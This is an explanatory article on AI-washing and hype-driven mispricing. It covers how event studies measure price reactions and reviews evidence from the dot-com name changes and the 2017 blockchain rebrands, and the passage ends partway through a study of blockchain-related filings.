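# AI-washing and hype-driven mispricing in financial markets: what the evidence shows

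## What is AI-washing, and how do researchers tell whether a label moved a price?

AI-washing means exaggerating or inventing a company's use of artificial intelligence to attract investors or customers or to raise its share price. The word copies "greenwashing", the older term for overstating an environmental record, and similar practices are decades older than current AI. During the "tronics boom" of 1959 to 1962, American promoters put garbled forms of the word "electronics" into the names of companies they were selling to the public. American Music Guild, which sold phonograph records door to door, became Space-Tone, and its shares went on sale at $2 and reached $14 within weeks. Owen Lamont, a portfolio manager at the investment firm Acadian and a former finance professor, retells that story from Burton Malkiel's *A Random Walk Down Wall Street* in *Name changes as a bubble symptom*.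 He compares it with the large price gains of companies that added ".com" to their names in the late 1990s, and with companies that turned to blockchain in 2017.

Financial economists can measure fairly well whether a label moved a price, using a method called the event study. It is much harder to establish whether the new price was wrong, for reasons that have little to do with AI.

### Four practices under one name

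The term entered US securities regulation on 5 December 2023, when Gary Gensler, then chair of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), told a conference that "one shouldn't greenwash, and one shouldn't AI wash", as PYMNTS reported in *SEC Chair Gensler Cautions Companies Against Inflating Their AI Claims*. Two months later, in *AI, Finance, Movies, and the Law*, a speech at Yale Law School, Gensler (2024) applied the term to companies raising money and to the advisers and brokers who handle other people's money. In March 2024 the SEC (2024) used it when announcing its first AI-washing cases, against two investment advisers. The charges rested on existing rules against misleading clients, because AI-washing is not an offence in its own right.

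At least four different practices now go by the name, and they differ in what is untrue about them.

In the simplest form of AI-washing, managers make a false claim. They say that the firm runs an AI model when it does not, or that the model does one job when it does another. Anyone with access to the firm's systems and staff list could check the claim.

Vague exaggeration is harder to identify, because a phrase such as "AI-powered" can describe both a firm that bought a chatbot subscription and one with two hundred machine-learning engineers. Lawyers call the emptiest language of this sort puffery, meaning promotional talk too general to mislead an investor. As a remedy, Gensler suggested that companies define what they mean by AI, including where in the business they use it and whether they built or bought it. Researchers have tried to measure the gap between companies' AI talk and their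 AI use from outside. Li (2025), in *AI Washing*, compared how much managers talked about AI on earnings calls with the share of the company's jobs whose descriptions contained AI terms.

Other companies rebrand around a sincere but unproven plan. In 2026 the shoe company Allbirds announced that it would move into AI and become NewBird AI, and its shares rose 582% in a day. Lamont saw no reason to doubt that the company meant it. Such a plan may fail without anyone having lied, so calling it AI-washing stretches the term, though the price chart can look just like that of a fraud.

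In an outright scam with an AI theme, the organisers use claims about AI to lure investors and take their money. There may be no operating company at all. Gensler's speech cited the SEC's 2023 suit against Mina Tadrus and Tadrus Capital, and a January 2024 alert on AI and investment fraud that the SEC issued with two other regulatory bodies.

Courts care a great deal whether a company's pivot was sincere or fraudulent, but an event study can produce the same number for both. It measures how buyers responded to the news, and buyers rarely know that day which kind of pivot they are looking at.

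### Why nobody can observe mispricing directly

Mispricing is a gap between an asset's market price and the value that available information supports. The price can be observed, but the value has to be estimated, often from probabilities that no data source records. Suppose a company worth $20 million announces an AI venture and its market value doubles. If the venture has a one-in-ten chance of becoming a business worth $200 million, the extra $20 million is about right. If the chance is one in a hundred, the venture is worth only $2 million and the company is overpriced by $18 million.

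Economists therefore look at returns instead. If buyers overpaid, those who bought after the jump should later earn less than a fair return for the risk they took. But deciding what return is fair requires a theory, which may itself be wrong. Suppose the stock returns 4% over a year in which similar-looking stocks return 10%. It may have been overpriced, or it may have been less risky than it looked, in which case 4% was fair. *Efficient Capital Markets* (Fama, 1991) argues that nobody can test whether prices properly reflect information without also testing a model of what "properly" means. Because of this joint-hypothesis problem, a failed test doesn't show whether the market mispriced the stock or the model was wrong.

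The problem is nearly harmless over a day or two but severe over a year or more, so findings about AI labels are less reliable when they measure price changes over longer periods.

### Building an event study

Researchers start with the event date, the first day investors could have traded on the news. For a rebrand, that is the day of the press release or regulatory filing, which may come weeks before the new name appears on the exchange. Because companies often publish after the market closes, researchers usually include the following day as well (MacKinlay, 1997, *Event Studies in Economics and Finance*). The days they examine are called the event window.

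Next the researcher needs to know how the stock normally behaves, and takes that from an estimation window, a stretch of trading before the event. MacKinlay's own worked example uses 250 trading days. Published studies range from 30 to 750, but results barely depend on the choice once the window is longer than about 100 days, according to EventStudyTools' *Event Study Application Blueprint*. The event itself stays out of this window, so that the jump under study cannot contaminate the picture of normal behaviour. Over these days the researcher fits a straight line relating the stock's daily return to the market's:

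expected return = alpha + beta × market return

Beta is the stock's sensitivity to the market. A stock with a beta of 1.5 has tended to rise 1.5% on days when the market rose 1%. Alpha is the average daily drift left over once the market's movement is accounted for. The abnormal return is whatever the line fails to predict:

abnormal return = actual return − expected return

If a stock has an alpha of 0 and a beta of 1.5, its expected return on a day when the market rises 1% is 0 + 1.5 × 1% = 1.5%. If the company announces an AI rebrand that day and the stock rises 30%, the abnormal return is 30% − 1.5% = 28.5%.

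Errors in the model of the normal return hardly matter here because the date is precise and the effect is large. The abnormal return would be 27% if the true beta were 3 and 30% if it were zero. For this reason Fama regarded event studies on daily returns as the cleanest evidence on how prices absorb news.

The cumulative abnormal return, or CAR, is the sum of the daily abnormal returns over the window. If the same stock falls 5% the next day in a flat market, its two-day CAR is 28.5% − 5% = 23.5%.

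One company's CAR proves little, because something unrelated may have happened on the same day. Researchers therefore average across many companies, lined up by event day rather than calendar date, in the hope that unrelated news will cancel out. They then compare the average with how much such stocks normally move. Kothari and Warner (2006), in *Econometrics of Event Studies*, sorted US listed companies from 1990 to 2002 by volatility. The typical daily movement (the standard deviation) was 1.4% in the least volatile tenth and 11.8% in the most volatile tenth, which consists largely of very small companies and low-priced shares. A jump of 28.5% is about twenty standard deviations for the least volatile stocks, far too large to be ordinary noise. For the most volatile, it is 2.4 standard deviations, which a stock would reach by chance about twice a year if its returns followed a bell curve.

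The more volatile the companies' share prices, the larger the sample needed to detect an abnormal return. In Kothari and Warner's calculations, a sample of 21 companies with the least volatile shares is enough to detect a 1% abnormal return 90% of the time. For companies with the most volatile shares, it takes 60 to detect a 5% abnormal return as reliably. Companies that rename themselves after a fashionable technology are mostly microcaps, listed companies with a tiny total market value, so the figure for the most volatile shares is the relevant one.

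### Adding returns or compounding them

Suppose a stock doubles on the day of its announcement and halves the next day. If the market is flat and alpha is zero, the stock's abnormal return each day equals its total return.

| Day | Closing price | Return that day | CAR so far | Return to someone who bought and held |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before | $1.00 | – | 0% | 0% |
| 1 | $2.00 | +100% | +100% | +100% |
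| 2 | $1.00 | −50% | +50% | 0% |

Suppose a stock's expected return is zero. If it doubles one day and halves the next, its cumulative abnormal return (CAR) is +50%, but a shareholder who held it for both days has made nothing. The CAR matches the profit of a trader who reset the stake to one dollar each morning, gaining a dollar and then losing fifty cents. Hardly anyone trades a microcap this way. The CAR can also overstate losses. A stock that halves three days running has a CAR of −150%, while its owner has lost 87.5%.

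The buy-and-hold abnormal return, or BHAR, compounds instead of adding. Over a period of T days or months it is

BHAR = (1 + R₁) × (1 + R₂) × … × (1 + R_T) − (1 + B₁) × (1 + B₂) × … × (1 + B_T)

where R is the stock's return in each period and B the return of a benchmark, often a similar company that did not have the event. In the table the BHAR is zero, which matches the holder's bank balance.

The CAR and the buy-and-hold return nearly agree for large, steady companies over a few days, but they differ more when daily moves are big or trading is thin. Suppose dealers will buy a penny stock at 9 cents and sell it at 10, and trades alternate between the two prices from day to day although nothing about the company changes. Each rise is a return of +11.1% and each fall is a return of −10%. After twenty such days, the CAR is about +11% and the buy-and-hold return is zero. MacKinlay warns that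 this upward bias is a particular danger for companies with low market values, whose dealers quote wide spreads, and recommends using buy-and-hold returns to avoid it.

Buy-and-hold returns have their own problems, which grow with the length of the window. Long-run returns are skewed to the right, because a share can lose at most 100% but can gain any amount. The benchmark also starts to matter. Kothari and Warner put a typical stock's expected return at about 0.05% a day, or 12 to 13% a year. If a researcher assumes a beta of 1.0 when the true figure is 1.5, the error is negligible on announcement day but reaches roughly six percentage points after a year. Such errors are more likely after a pivot, because a beta estimated while the company sold shoes is a poor guide to its risk as an AI business. Abnormal returns are also harder to detect over long windows. Kothari and Warner estimate that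 six average stocks are enough to detect a 10% abnormal return that arrives on a single known day, but if the same return is spread over six months, even 200 stocks would reveal it only 65% of the time. They quote three other specialists who call the analysis of long-run abnormal returns "treacherous".

Studies of AI claims need to measure both the initial price jump and later performance. Li, for example, used three-day cumulative abnormal returns (CARs) around earnings announcements and buy-and-hold abnormal returns (BHARs) over horizons of 180 days and longer. The three-day results are more reliable.

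### Other ways to get the wrong answer

News of a rebrand sometimes leaks. If insiders or their friends buy in the week before the announcement, part of the gain comes before the event date and a narrow event window misses it. If the early buying falls inside the estimation window, it also inflates alpha, so the researcher subtracts some of the effect as if it were part of the stock's normal return. A wider event window captures the early gain but also more unrelated news, so no single length suits every sample.

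The most serious difficulty in studying labels is probably that companies often announce several things at once. A company that changes its name usually announces a new strategy with it, and may add a financing deal or a new chief executive. The abnormal return reflects all of this news together. The 1969 study of stock splits by Fama and three colleagues, which set the pattern for later work, faced the same problem and had to separate out the effect of dividend increases announced at the same time. Researchers can drop events with competing news, but this shrinks the sample. They can also compare companies that changed their business along with their name against companies that changed little except the name. If share prices in both groups jump equally, the label looks like the cause.

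Thin trading also distorts prices. A "daily" closing price is the price of the last trade, which for an obscure share may be days old, so a single recorded return can cover a week of news. Earlier research that MacKinlay surveys found that correcting for thin trading raised the betas of such shares by 10 to 20% but made little difference to abnormal returns. The error in beta therefore seems a minor concern, but investors may still have been unable to sell in any quantity at the recorded price.

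A few extreme companies can produce an average that describes none of the others. If one stock in a sample of 30 rises 582% and the other 29 do not move, the mean abnormal return is 19.4% and the median is zero. Comparing the mean and median is the quickest check on any claim about the average effect of rebranding, and a study that gives only the mean deserves suspicion when the sample is small.

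Price data that covers only companies still trading leaves out the ones that failed, which can make returns look better than they were. Suppose ten companies rebrand, four go bust and leave the exchange, and the other six end the year at the price where they began. A researcher using only the six survivors will find an average return of zero, but an investor who put equal amounts into all ten lost 40%. Long-run studies therefore have to follow delisted companies to their last recoverable value, which is hard when the shares move to the over-the-counter market, away from the main exchanges.

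Finally, fashionable rebrands cluster in the same few months, so the companies' later returns overlap and are exposed to the same booms and slumps. Thirty companies that fall together when a theme goes out of favour are closer to one observation than to thirty. Kothari and Warner show that with 100 companies whose abnormal returns have an average correlation of only 0.02, a test that ignores the correlation overstates its statistical strength by a factor of 1.73. One remedy is to form a portfolio each month of every company that rebranded within the past year or two, and test that single series of returns against known risk factors. This accounts for the overlap, but it gives a month with two rebrands the same weight as a month with twenty. If managers rebrand when investors are overpaying, the method is least able to detect mispricing when it is greatest.

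### What a later fall in price proves

A reversal, the later loss of some or all of a price gain, suggests overpricing, but it is weaker evidence than it looks. A stock that doubles on an AI announcement and falls back within the year may have been overpriced from the start. The higher price may also have been a reasonable bet on a plan that later failed, as most new ventures do. One company's price history isn't enough to distinguish these explanations.

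A large sample helps, since good bets should pay off often enough to offset the failures. If rebranded companies underperform on average, across several years and different market conditions, bad luck is a poor explanation. The joint-test problem remains, though, and Fama gives an example from research on mergers. Early studies found that the shares of acquiring companies gradually fell after the deal, as if investors were slow to notice that the buyer had overpaid. Other researchers blamed the way those studies measured abnormal returns, and a later study of about 400 acquirers from 1982 to 1986 found no such decline. Fama also objects more generally that a slow fall from a high price looks the same whether a bubble is deflating or investors' required return has rationally changed.

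A quick reversal is stronger evidence of mispricing than a slow one. If a stock loses most of a 28.5% gain within a week without further news, no plausible change in risk explains the reversal. Either the stock was overpriced on the first day or brief buying pressure raised the price of a thinly traded share, and for a microcap these may be the same thing.

Researchers can conclude even less when the price does not reverse. The first price may have been right, the whole category may have stayed overpriced for longer than the study ran, or the worst performers may have dropped out of the data.

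Some evidence does not depend on a fair-return model, because it comes from companies that had no relevant news. Lamont points to Greenland Technologies, a New Jersey industrial machinery company whose shares swung in 2025 and 2026 on political news about the territory of Greenland. That news had no bearing on the company's profits, so buyers were responding to its name.

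## Did adding ".com" to a company's name raise its share price?

In the late 1990s, adding ".com" to a company's name raised its share price by about 74% on average within ten days, although nearly all the companies in the best-known study were obscure and traded outside the main exchanges. Economists had studied corporate name changes since at least 1982 and had found very little gain from them.

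### What a new name was worth before the internet

Early American studies of name changes mostly covered established companies. Howe (1982) found no price reaction. Bosch and Hirschey (1989) studied 79 companies and found that share prices rose in the days up to and including the announcement, but that the rise reversed over the following ten days. The gain over the full 21-day period was 1.62%, too small to distinguish from chance, according to the literature review in *How Much Is Blockchain Related News Worth?* (Ji and Jiang, 2023). An early version of Karpoff and Rankine's *In search of a signaling effect* reported a two-day gain of 1.9% for 40 companies, but the published version (1994) reported a statistically insignificant 0.4%.

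The largest sample of that period comes from Aaby, Zwirlein and Borstadt, in *The Wealth Effects of Proactive and Reactive Corporate Name Change Strategies* (1993). They collected 151 companies on the New York and American exchanges that changed their names between 1976 and 1987. They dropped name changes that came with a merger and companies that made other news within ten days of the announcement. Companies had to notify the exchange two weeks in advance, and the exchange told its member firms a week later, so traders could have known about the change before newspaper readers did. The researchers therefore measured the cumulative abnormal return (CAR) over four windows around the newspaper announcement.

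| Companies | 2 days | 6 days | 11 days | 21 days |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All 151 | 0.6% | 1.1% | 0.5% | 1.4% |
| 59 that changed the whole name | 0.9% | 2.1% | 2.5% | 3.2% |
| 92 that changed part of it | 0.5% | 0.4% | −0.8% | 0.0% |

Only the gains for complete changes over the three longer windows were statistically significant at the 5% level. Aaby and colleagues explain that because a complete change is expensive, investors may reasonably have taken it as a sign that managers were committed to a new strategy. United Airlines' parent, for example, spent a year and $7.3 million on becoming Allegis. A partial change usually reflected something that had already happened, as when Melville Shoe became Melville. DeFanti's 2006 dissertation on 183 American renamings grouped the changes differently but found a similar pattern. Share prices rose when the new name was meant to change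 the company's image, but not when it followed a merger, a sale or a reorganisation.

All of this is consistent with markets pricing companies sensibly, because a 3% gain is a believable response to news about a company's strategy.

The "tronics" renamings of 1959 to 1962 are weak evidence of an early exception. The best-known case, Space-Tone, took its new name before it sold any shares to the public, so no price exists under the old name. Its rise from $2 to $14 shows that the promoters set the offer price far below what buyers would pay, but not what buyers would have paid for shares in the same phonograph record company under its old name, American Music Guild. According to Malkiel, whose account Lamont quotes, promoters brought out more new issues in those years than in any earlier period, and other new shares may have jumped as well.

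### Ninety-five companies with new names

The dot-com boom produced a better test, because many of the companies that adopted internet names already had traded shares. In 1998, for example, International Food & Beverage became Internet Business's International. It is one of several drinks companies that Lamont has found making such name changes in different booms.

Cooper, Dimitrov and Rau (2001), in *A Rose.com by Any Other Name*, studied 95 companies that took internet-related names in 1998 and 1999. The companies' average cumulative abnormal return over the ten days surrounding the announcement was about 74%, more than twenty times the 21-day gain for complete name changes in the older sample.

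Chance can't explain an average as large as 74%. Kothari and Warner's most volatile tenth of American listed shares had a typical daily movement of 11.8%. If movements are independent across days and shares, that implies a typical ten-day movement of about 37% for one share and just under 4% for the average of 95 shares, which puts 74% about nineteen standard errors from zero. The shares in this sample may have been even more volatile, and they probably moved together somewhat because they were part of the same fashion. Even with twice the volatility and an average correlation of 0.02, the result would be more than five standard errors from zero.

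A shareholder's gain is less clear, because a CAR adds up daily abnormal returns without compounding them. In a flat market, a CAR of 74% could mean a gain of 104% if the share rose 7.4% on each of ten days, or only 12% if it rose 124% one day and fell 50% the next.

Cooper and colleagues also compared companies by how deeply they were involved with the internet, and found a similar jump in share price at every level. If investors had been responding to information about the business, the jumps should have differed. A company that already made its money online gave investors almost no information by adding ".com", while a company with no internet business was at least announcing an intention to start one. The economists concluded that a "mere association with the Internet" was enough to raise a company's value.

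That conclusion is a little too strong for a sample of this size. If the 95 companies fell into four equal groups, each group's average would have a standard error of nearly 8 percentage points at the volatility assumed above. Two groups would have to differ by roughly 20 points for the difference to be reliably detectable. The data rule out the idea that only real internet companies gained, but those companies may still have gained moderately more than the others.

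### Whether substance added anything

*What's in a name.com?* (Lee, 2001) found some evidence that adding ".com" raised share prices. Prices and trading volume rose significantly after companies announced ".com" names, and the reaction was significantly larger for companies that also made other strategic investments than for those that changed only their names.

The two papers can both be right, because Cooper and colleagues sorted companies by how much internet business each already had, and Lee sorted them by what else each was doing when it changed its name. A chain of shops with no website could fall in Cooper's lowest group and Lee's more favoured group if it announced an online venture along with its new name.

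Lee's result fits two explanations. Investors may have been telling serious plans from empty ones, in which case they weren't as foolish as the 74% figure suggests. Or two pieces of fashionable news may have attracted more buyers than one. Trading volume would have risen in either case, so the increase doesn't help to decide between them. To do that, a researcher would need to know whether the companies with the extra investments later did better as businesses.

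The evidence supports the claim that companies could get a large price gain in the dot-com boom without having a real internet business. It no longer supports the broader claim that having one made no difference.

### Who was trading these shares

Lamont points out that almost all of the 95 companies traded over the counter on the "pink sheets", a system of dealer quotations for shares not listed on the main exchanges. This affects how to interpret the result.

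The comparison with older studies is less clean than it looks, because Aaby and colleagues accepted only companies listed on the two big exchanges whose renaming had appeared in the *Wall Street Journal*. The newspaper reported that 1,382 companies changed their names in 1986, but its index listed 52. The gap between 3% and 74% therefore reflects the boom and the type of company as well as the label. An unknown company may gain from any name change because the announcement brings it to the attention of people who had never heard of it. The fairest baseline would be over-the-counter companies that took ordinary new names in the same months.

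The dollar gains from adding ".com" were also small. In the older sample, complete name changes raised a company's market value by 3.2%, which averaged $19.4 million because the companies were large. A company that gained 74% would have had to be worth about $26 million beforehand to add as much.

Thin trading also limited who could collect the gain. Someone with a few hundred shares might have been able to sell at the higher price, but a founder who owned a third of the company would probably have pushed the price down by selling.

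The effect was still real, because people did pay those prices. But the buyers who set them were a small and unusual group, so their enthusiasm is weak evidence of how professional investors valued large internet companies in the same months.

### What "permanent" meant

Cooper and colleagues found no downward drift after the announcements and called the increase in value "large and permanent". The claim that it was large holds up better than the claim that it was permanent.

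The absence of drift rules out a brief rush of orders in thinly traded shares as the cause of the jump. If that had been the cause, the price should have fallen back within days or weeks, once the rush ended. Instead, buyers kept valuing the companies at the higher level for as long as the study followed them.

But these companies renamed themselves in 1998 and 1999, before the Nasdaq Composite index peaked on 10 March 2000. By October 2002 the index had fallen 78%. A study of renamings in a rising market can show that renamed companies kept their gains while investors still liked internet shares, but not that the gains were justified, because the whole category may have been overpriced throughout. Abnormal returns are a particularly poor guide here because they measure a share's performance relative to the market, not whether the market itself is overpriced.

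The label lost its appeal soon after the boom ended. In *When Good Names Go Bad*, Glynn and Marquis (2004) followed Egghead, a software company that was the first to add "dot-com" to its name. They then compared companies with such names after the crash, using public perceptions and financial valuations, and concluded that a respectable name could become a liability "rather quickly". John Wade, chief financial officer of the internet company Aptimus, told the magazine *CFO* that the company had deliberately left ".com" out of its name because the previous year's reasons for including it now applied "in the exact reverse".

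### Taking the label off again

*Managerial actions in response to a market downturn* (2005), by Cooper, Khorana and colleagues, examined name changes after the crash of mid-2000. The team included two of the three economists behind the 2001 paper. Additions of ".com" had become much rarer and deletions had multiplied. According to Rau's summary of this research, *Name Changes*, companies that removed the label earned a cumulative abnormal return of about 64% over the sixty days surrounding the announcement. Techdirt's *New Names Good For Dot-Coms* (2002), an early account of the work, reported that companies that had both adopted and dropped the label did even better.

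Shares in companies that added and later dropped ".com" could have done better overall and still lost money. A hypothetical $1 share that gained 74% when the company added ".com", fell 78% with the Nasdaq, and then gained 64% when the company dropped the label would end at about 63 cents. A share that only suffered the fall would end at 22 cents.

Reasonable pricing could explain either gain on its own, but it is hard to explain both that way. In early 1999 investors expected large profits from the internet, so a company's move online was good news. By late 2000 they expected losses, so a company's retreat was also good news. Both explanations require the name change to reveal something real about the business. The 2001 paper makes that difficult to believe, because companies with very different amounts of internet business had similar gains. The size of the gains is also hard to explain.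 Investors would have had to learn, twice within a couple of years, that the company was worth over 50% more than they had thought, from an inexpensive announcement that managers had already shown they could reverse.

A simpler explanation is that some investors judged companies by category. They bought anything that sounded like an internet company while the category was popular and avoided it afterwards, and a new name moved a company into or out of that category. Rau thinks managers understood this and timed their announcements accordingly, which economists call catering. Cooper, Rau and a co-author found that mutual funds behaved similarly, tending to rename themselves after whichever investment style had recently done well.

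Still, the deletion result is weaker evidence than the addition result, mainly because companies were not assigned to the two groups at random. A company that dropped ".com" in 2001 had survived until then and had some other identity to present, which are signs of health that many of its rivals lacked. While Wade's company was avoiding the label, for example, it was also pursuing clients that had been in business for fifty years, and shareholders might have welcomed that under any name.

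Managers may also prefer to relaunch a company when things have begun to improve, perhaps after finding new money or a big customer. A sixty-day window around the announcement is long enough to include that improvement, and some of the gain may have come before investors heard about the name. Spread evenly, 64% over sixty days is a little over 1% a day, compared with more than 7% a day for the additions. Ordinary noise is also greater over the longer window: a share that typically moves 11.8% in a day typically moves about 91% over sixty days, compared with 37% over ten.

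A wrong estimate of market risk is unlikely to explain much of the 64-point abnormal return. If the researchers had set the companies' beta too high by a full point, and the market had fallen 15% during the window, the error would account for 15 of those points and leave 49.

Another possible explanation is that shorter names are easier to read. Green and Jame (2013), as summarised in Afrifa and Amankwah-Amoah's *Beyond Labels* (2024), found that when American companies changed to names that were easier to process, they gained shareholders, their shares became easier to trade and their value rose. This might help explain a gain from dropping ".com", but not the gains from adding it in 1999.

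Researchers could better judge how much of the 64% came from the name itself by comparing companies that dropped the label but kept the same business with companies that dropped it as they left the internet business.

### Mixed results from other samples

Studies of company name changes in general, most of which had nothing to do with the internet, disagree about whether a new name raises or lowers the share price.

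In *The impact of name changes on company value*, Mase (2009) studied British companies from 1994 to 2004, a period that includes both the boom and the crash, and found consistent abnormal returns. Their sign depended on the kind of change. Shareholders welcomed names that added something to the existing one and disliked names that dropped part of it. Adding or removing the word "group" could also affect the price considerably. British shareholders' general dislike of shortened names seems to conflict with the price gains American companies saw after dropping ".com", unless American investors were reacting to the loss of that particular word.

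*What's in a Name?* (Josev, Chan and Faff, 2004) examined 107 listed Australian companies that changed their names between January 1995 and December 1999, analysing the dot-com companies separately. Overall, it found some evidence of negative abnormal returns, especially after major changes. In the older American sample, only major changes were followed by gains. The Australian sample covers most of the same boom in which American companies were gaining 74% around dot-com name changes, so a booming stock market was evidently not enough to make new names profitable in general.

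A later American study by Devos, Huang and Zhou (2021), which Afrifa and Amankwah-Amoah review too, also found that the market reacted negatively to name changes. It used 40,630 yearly company records from 1987 to 2017. Companies that changed their names tended to be ones investors had poorer information about. That is a plausible reason for investors to be cautious, since a company with something to hide has more use for a new name than one with a good reputation.

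*Fresh look or false advertising* reports that share prices and trading rose when Chinese companies announced new names, especially when the purpose was to improve the company's image. Over the longer run, buy-and-hold abnormal returns were negative, a decline that the dot-com sample could not show. Companies with poor finances and bad press were more likely to rename themselves, so some of the decline may be due to those problems rather than to buyers' mistakes. The initial overreaction also shrank over time.

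## What happened to companies that rebranded around blockchain?

Companies that rebranded around blockchain usually saw their share prices jump on the news, and most later lost much of the gain, in some samples within a month. Blockchain is the shared digital ledger behind bitcoin and other cryptocurrencies. Bitcoin rose from $900 in January 2017 to a peak of more than $19,500 that December, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Riding the Mania of Blockchain* (2019), and companies with no connection to the technology began announcing moves into it.

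### Long Island Iced Tea

The best-known example was Long Island Iced Tea Corp., a New York drinks company listed on Nasdaq. On 21 December 2017 it announced that it was becoming Long Blockchain Corp. and would shift its main focus from drinks to exploring and investing in blockchain. The company's plans were never very clear, according to Baker McKenzie's *SEC Delists the Iced Tea Company That Added Blockchain to Its Name* (2021), and the company warned in one of its press releases that "there can be no assurance" that it would develop the technology or profit from it.

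Published accounts put the jump anywhere from 180% to over 500%, mainly because they measure different things. The shares closed that day at $6.91, more than 180% above the previous close, according to the SEC's *Complaint* (2021) in a later insider-trading case. The "almost 300%" that Lamont quotes fits the day's highest price, since Fortune (2018) reported a rise from roughly $2 to over $9.

The complaint also gives an intraday spike of 388%, which is probably a slip. Fortune's figures imply a previous close of about $2.44, so a 388% rise would have taken the shares to nearly $12. A peak at 388% of the previous close would have been about $9.47, a rise of 288%, which matches the other accounts. Fortune's *This Iced Tea Company Pivoted to Blockchain* (2017), published that morning, reported a six-fold rise, and CoinDesk later reported a gain of over 500%. Both imply a price above $14, so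 they probably reflect a few trades before the market opened.

The shares soon fell below $4 and then swung widely. On 9 January 2018 they closed at $5.80, 138% above their price before the announcement but 16% below their close on announcement day.

Long Blockchain, formerly Long Island Iced Tea, announced plans to buy bitcoin-mining hardware but did not carry them out, and the SEC later concluded that its blockchain business "never became operational", according to Crowdfund Insider's *US SEC Suspends Trading of Iced Tea Company that Pivoted to Blockchain*. Nasdaq sent the company a delisting notice on 16 February 2018, eight weeks after it announced the rebrand. Nasdaq staff believed that the company had made public statements "designed to mislead investors", according to Crowdfund Insider's *Long Blockchain, Previously Listed as Long Island Iced Tea, Receives De-Listing Notice*.

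Long Blockchain's shares moved to the over-the-counter market. The company's last financial report covered the quarter ending in September 2018, and the SEC cited the missing reports when it revoked the shares' registration in February 2021, according to Bloomberg's *Crypto-Craze Icon Long Blockchain Has Shares Delisted by SEC*. The revocation ended public trading in the shares.

Five months later the SEC (2021) charged three men with insider trading. It alleged that Eric Watson, the controlling shareholder, gave his broker, Oliver-Barret Lindsay, a draft of the press release, and that Lindsay tipped off a friend, Gannon Giguiere. Giguiere bought 35,000 shares the day before the announcement and sold them within two hours of it, making $162,500. He settled in December 2023 for a $325,000 penalty, twice that profit, according to the SEC (2024). Lindsay settled in September 2024 for $75,000.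 Neither man admitted or denied the allegations. Watson fought the case, and in June 2025 a federal court refused to dismiss it, according to the SEC (2025).

The charges concerned secret trading before the announcement. The SEC treated the news as important to investors but did not accuse the three men of lying to the public about blockchain.

### Companies that changed their names

Jain and Jain (2019), in *Blockchain hysteria*, studied ten companies that added "blockchain" or "bitcoin" to their names. The companies earned significant positive abnormal returns for two months, but these turned negative five months after the change. The pattern suggests overpricing, but ten companies with such volatile shares are too few to show how large the effect was.

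*The Impact of Blockchain Related Name Changes on Corporate Performance* (Akyildirim, Corbet and colleagues, 2020) covers a larger sample of 82 name changes in 13 countries between December 2015 and June 2019. Thirty-one companies took crypto-related names, including a gold company that became Hive Blockchain and a Hong Kong tea maker that became Blockchain Group. The 51 that took ordinary new names form the comparison group.

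On the first day after the announcement, the crypto group gained 32.1% more than the stock exchanges its members traded on, and the ordinary group gained 5.5%. The gap probably overstates the effect of the word, because the ordinary group included large, established companies such as TC Energy and Paddy Power Betfair. The sample also included only companies with a market value above $50 million during the period analysed. If that period included the weeks after the announcement, some tiny companies may have qualified only because their shares had jumped.

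Later summaries often say the 32% gain shrank to 3.5% within 30 days. The paper's figures appear to show this, but that reading may be wrong.

| Days after announcement | 1 | 3 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 30 | 180 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reported abnormal return | 32.1% | 15.8% | 8.8% | 4.6% | 5.0% | 3.5% | 0.8% |
| Reported figure × number of days | 32% | 48% | 44% | 46% | 100% | 105% | 140% |

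Akyildirim and colleagues label the reported figures cumulative abnormal returns. But over the first ten days, the figures shrink almost in proportion to the increase in the window's length, which is what would happen if a steady total were divided by the number of days. The figures for ordinary name changes follow the same pattern, staying between 3% and 6% over those ten days when multiplied by the number of days. If the figures are daily averages, the crypto group lost nothing in the first month and had gained about 105% by the end of it. The 3.5% is therefore poor evidence of a rapid reversal.

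The same paper contains more reliable evidence that the gains faded. In a separate regression that adjusted for market movements, 25 of the 31 crypto companies had higher daily returns than usual in the first five days after the name change. Over the whole period after the change, only nine did, and none of those nine differences was statistically significant. A few big winners could have kept the average high while most of the group fell.

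Companies' net income and leverage (debt divided by equity) were also significantly lower in the quarter after a crypto-related name change. Ordinary name changes had no such effect. Akyildirim and colleagues found this in seven quarters of results, from late 2017 to mid-2019, after controlling for twelve characteristics such as size, past returns and trading costs. They suggest that entering a speculative business reduces a company's trade and makes lenders more reluctant to lend to it.

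The fall in leverage may have a simpler explanation. A company that sells new shares after a price jump has more equity, so its ratio of debt to equity falls even if lenders are as willing as before. Fortress Blockchain, one of the Canadian companies in the sample, issued 71.2 million shares in the transaction in which it took that name. The fall in profit may also reflect which companies chose to rename themselves, since a company with a healthy business had less reason to change its name.

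*Game of names*, by Sharma and Paul (2021), found that crypto-related name changes brought larger gains in price and trading volume than other name changes did. Neither outliers nor standard risk factors explained the difference. The gains were larger when enthusiasm for cryptocurrencies was high.

### Announcements without a new name

A company's shares could also jump without a name change. In January 2018 Kodak, listed on the New York Stock Exchange, announced a cryptocurrency project called KodakCoin. Its shares rose 311%, from $3.10 to $12.75, in less than 24 hours, according to Akyildirim and colleagues. Afterwards the shares moved more closely with bitcoin.

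Ji and Jiang studied 23 American companies that announced a move into blockchain, and found an average two-day cumulative abnormal return of 81%. The largest gain, 286%, was among companies that had both changed their names and done earlier blockchain work. The subgroup averages add up only if that group contained a single company and just three of the 23 changed their names. The study therefore provides little evidence about the effect of changing names, and more about the other twenty companies, which gained an average of 71% without changing theirs.

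Ten of the 23 companies had no earlier involvement in blockchain. They gained 101% on average, compared with 65% for the other 13. In mainland China and Hong Kong, 24 companies gained only 9% on average, and many later fell back to their old prices or below.

The American shares had already gained 43% in the fourteen trading days before the announcement. Leaks like the one alleged at Long Island Iced Tea could explain some of that gain. Managers may also have made their announcements when their shares were already rising.

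Stephanie Cheng, Gus De Franco, Haibo Jiang and Pengkai Lin provide the most careful evidence on empty announcements. They searched every Form 8-K, the filing in which American companies report important events, from 2009 to June 2018. They found 224 companies that mentioned blockchain, bitcoin or cryptocurrency, and had enough data to study 82 of them.

One study sorted companies into two groups based on the first filing in which each mentioned blockchain. "Speculative" companies had no track record or serious commitment, and tended to mention blockchain vaguely, alongside future plans or a change of directors. "Existing" companies reported something more solid, such as a product or an acquisition. Speculative companies made up 77% of those that filed after January 2017, when the number of filings rose sharply.

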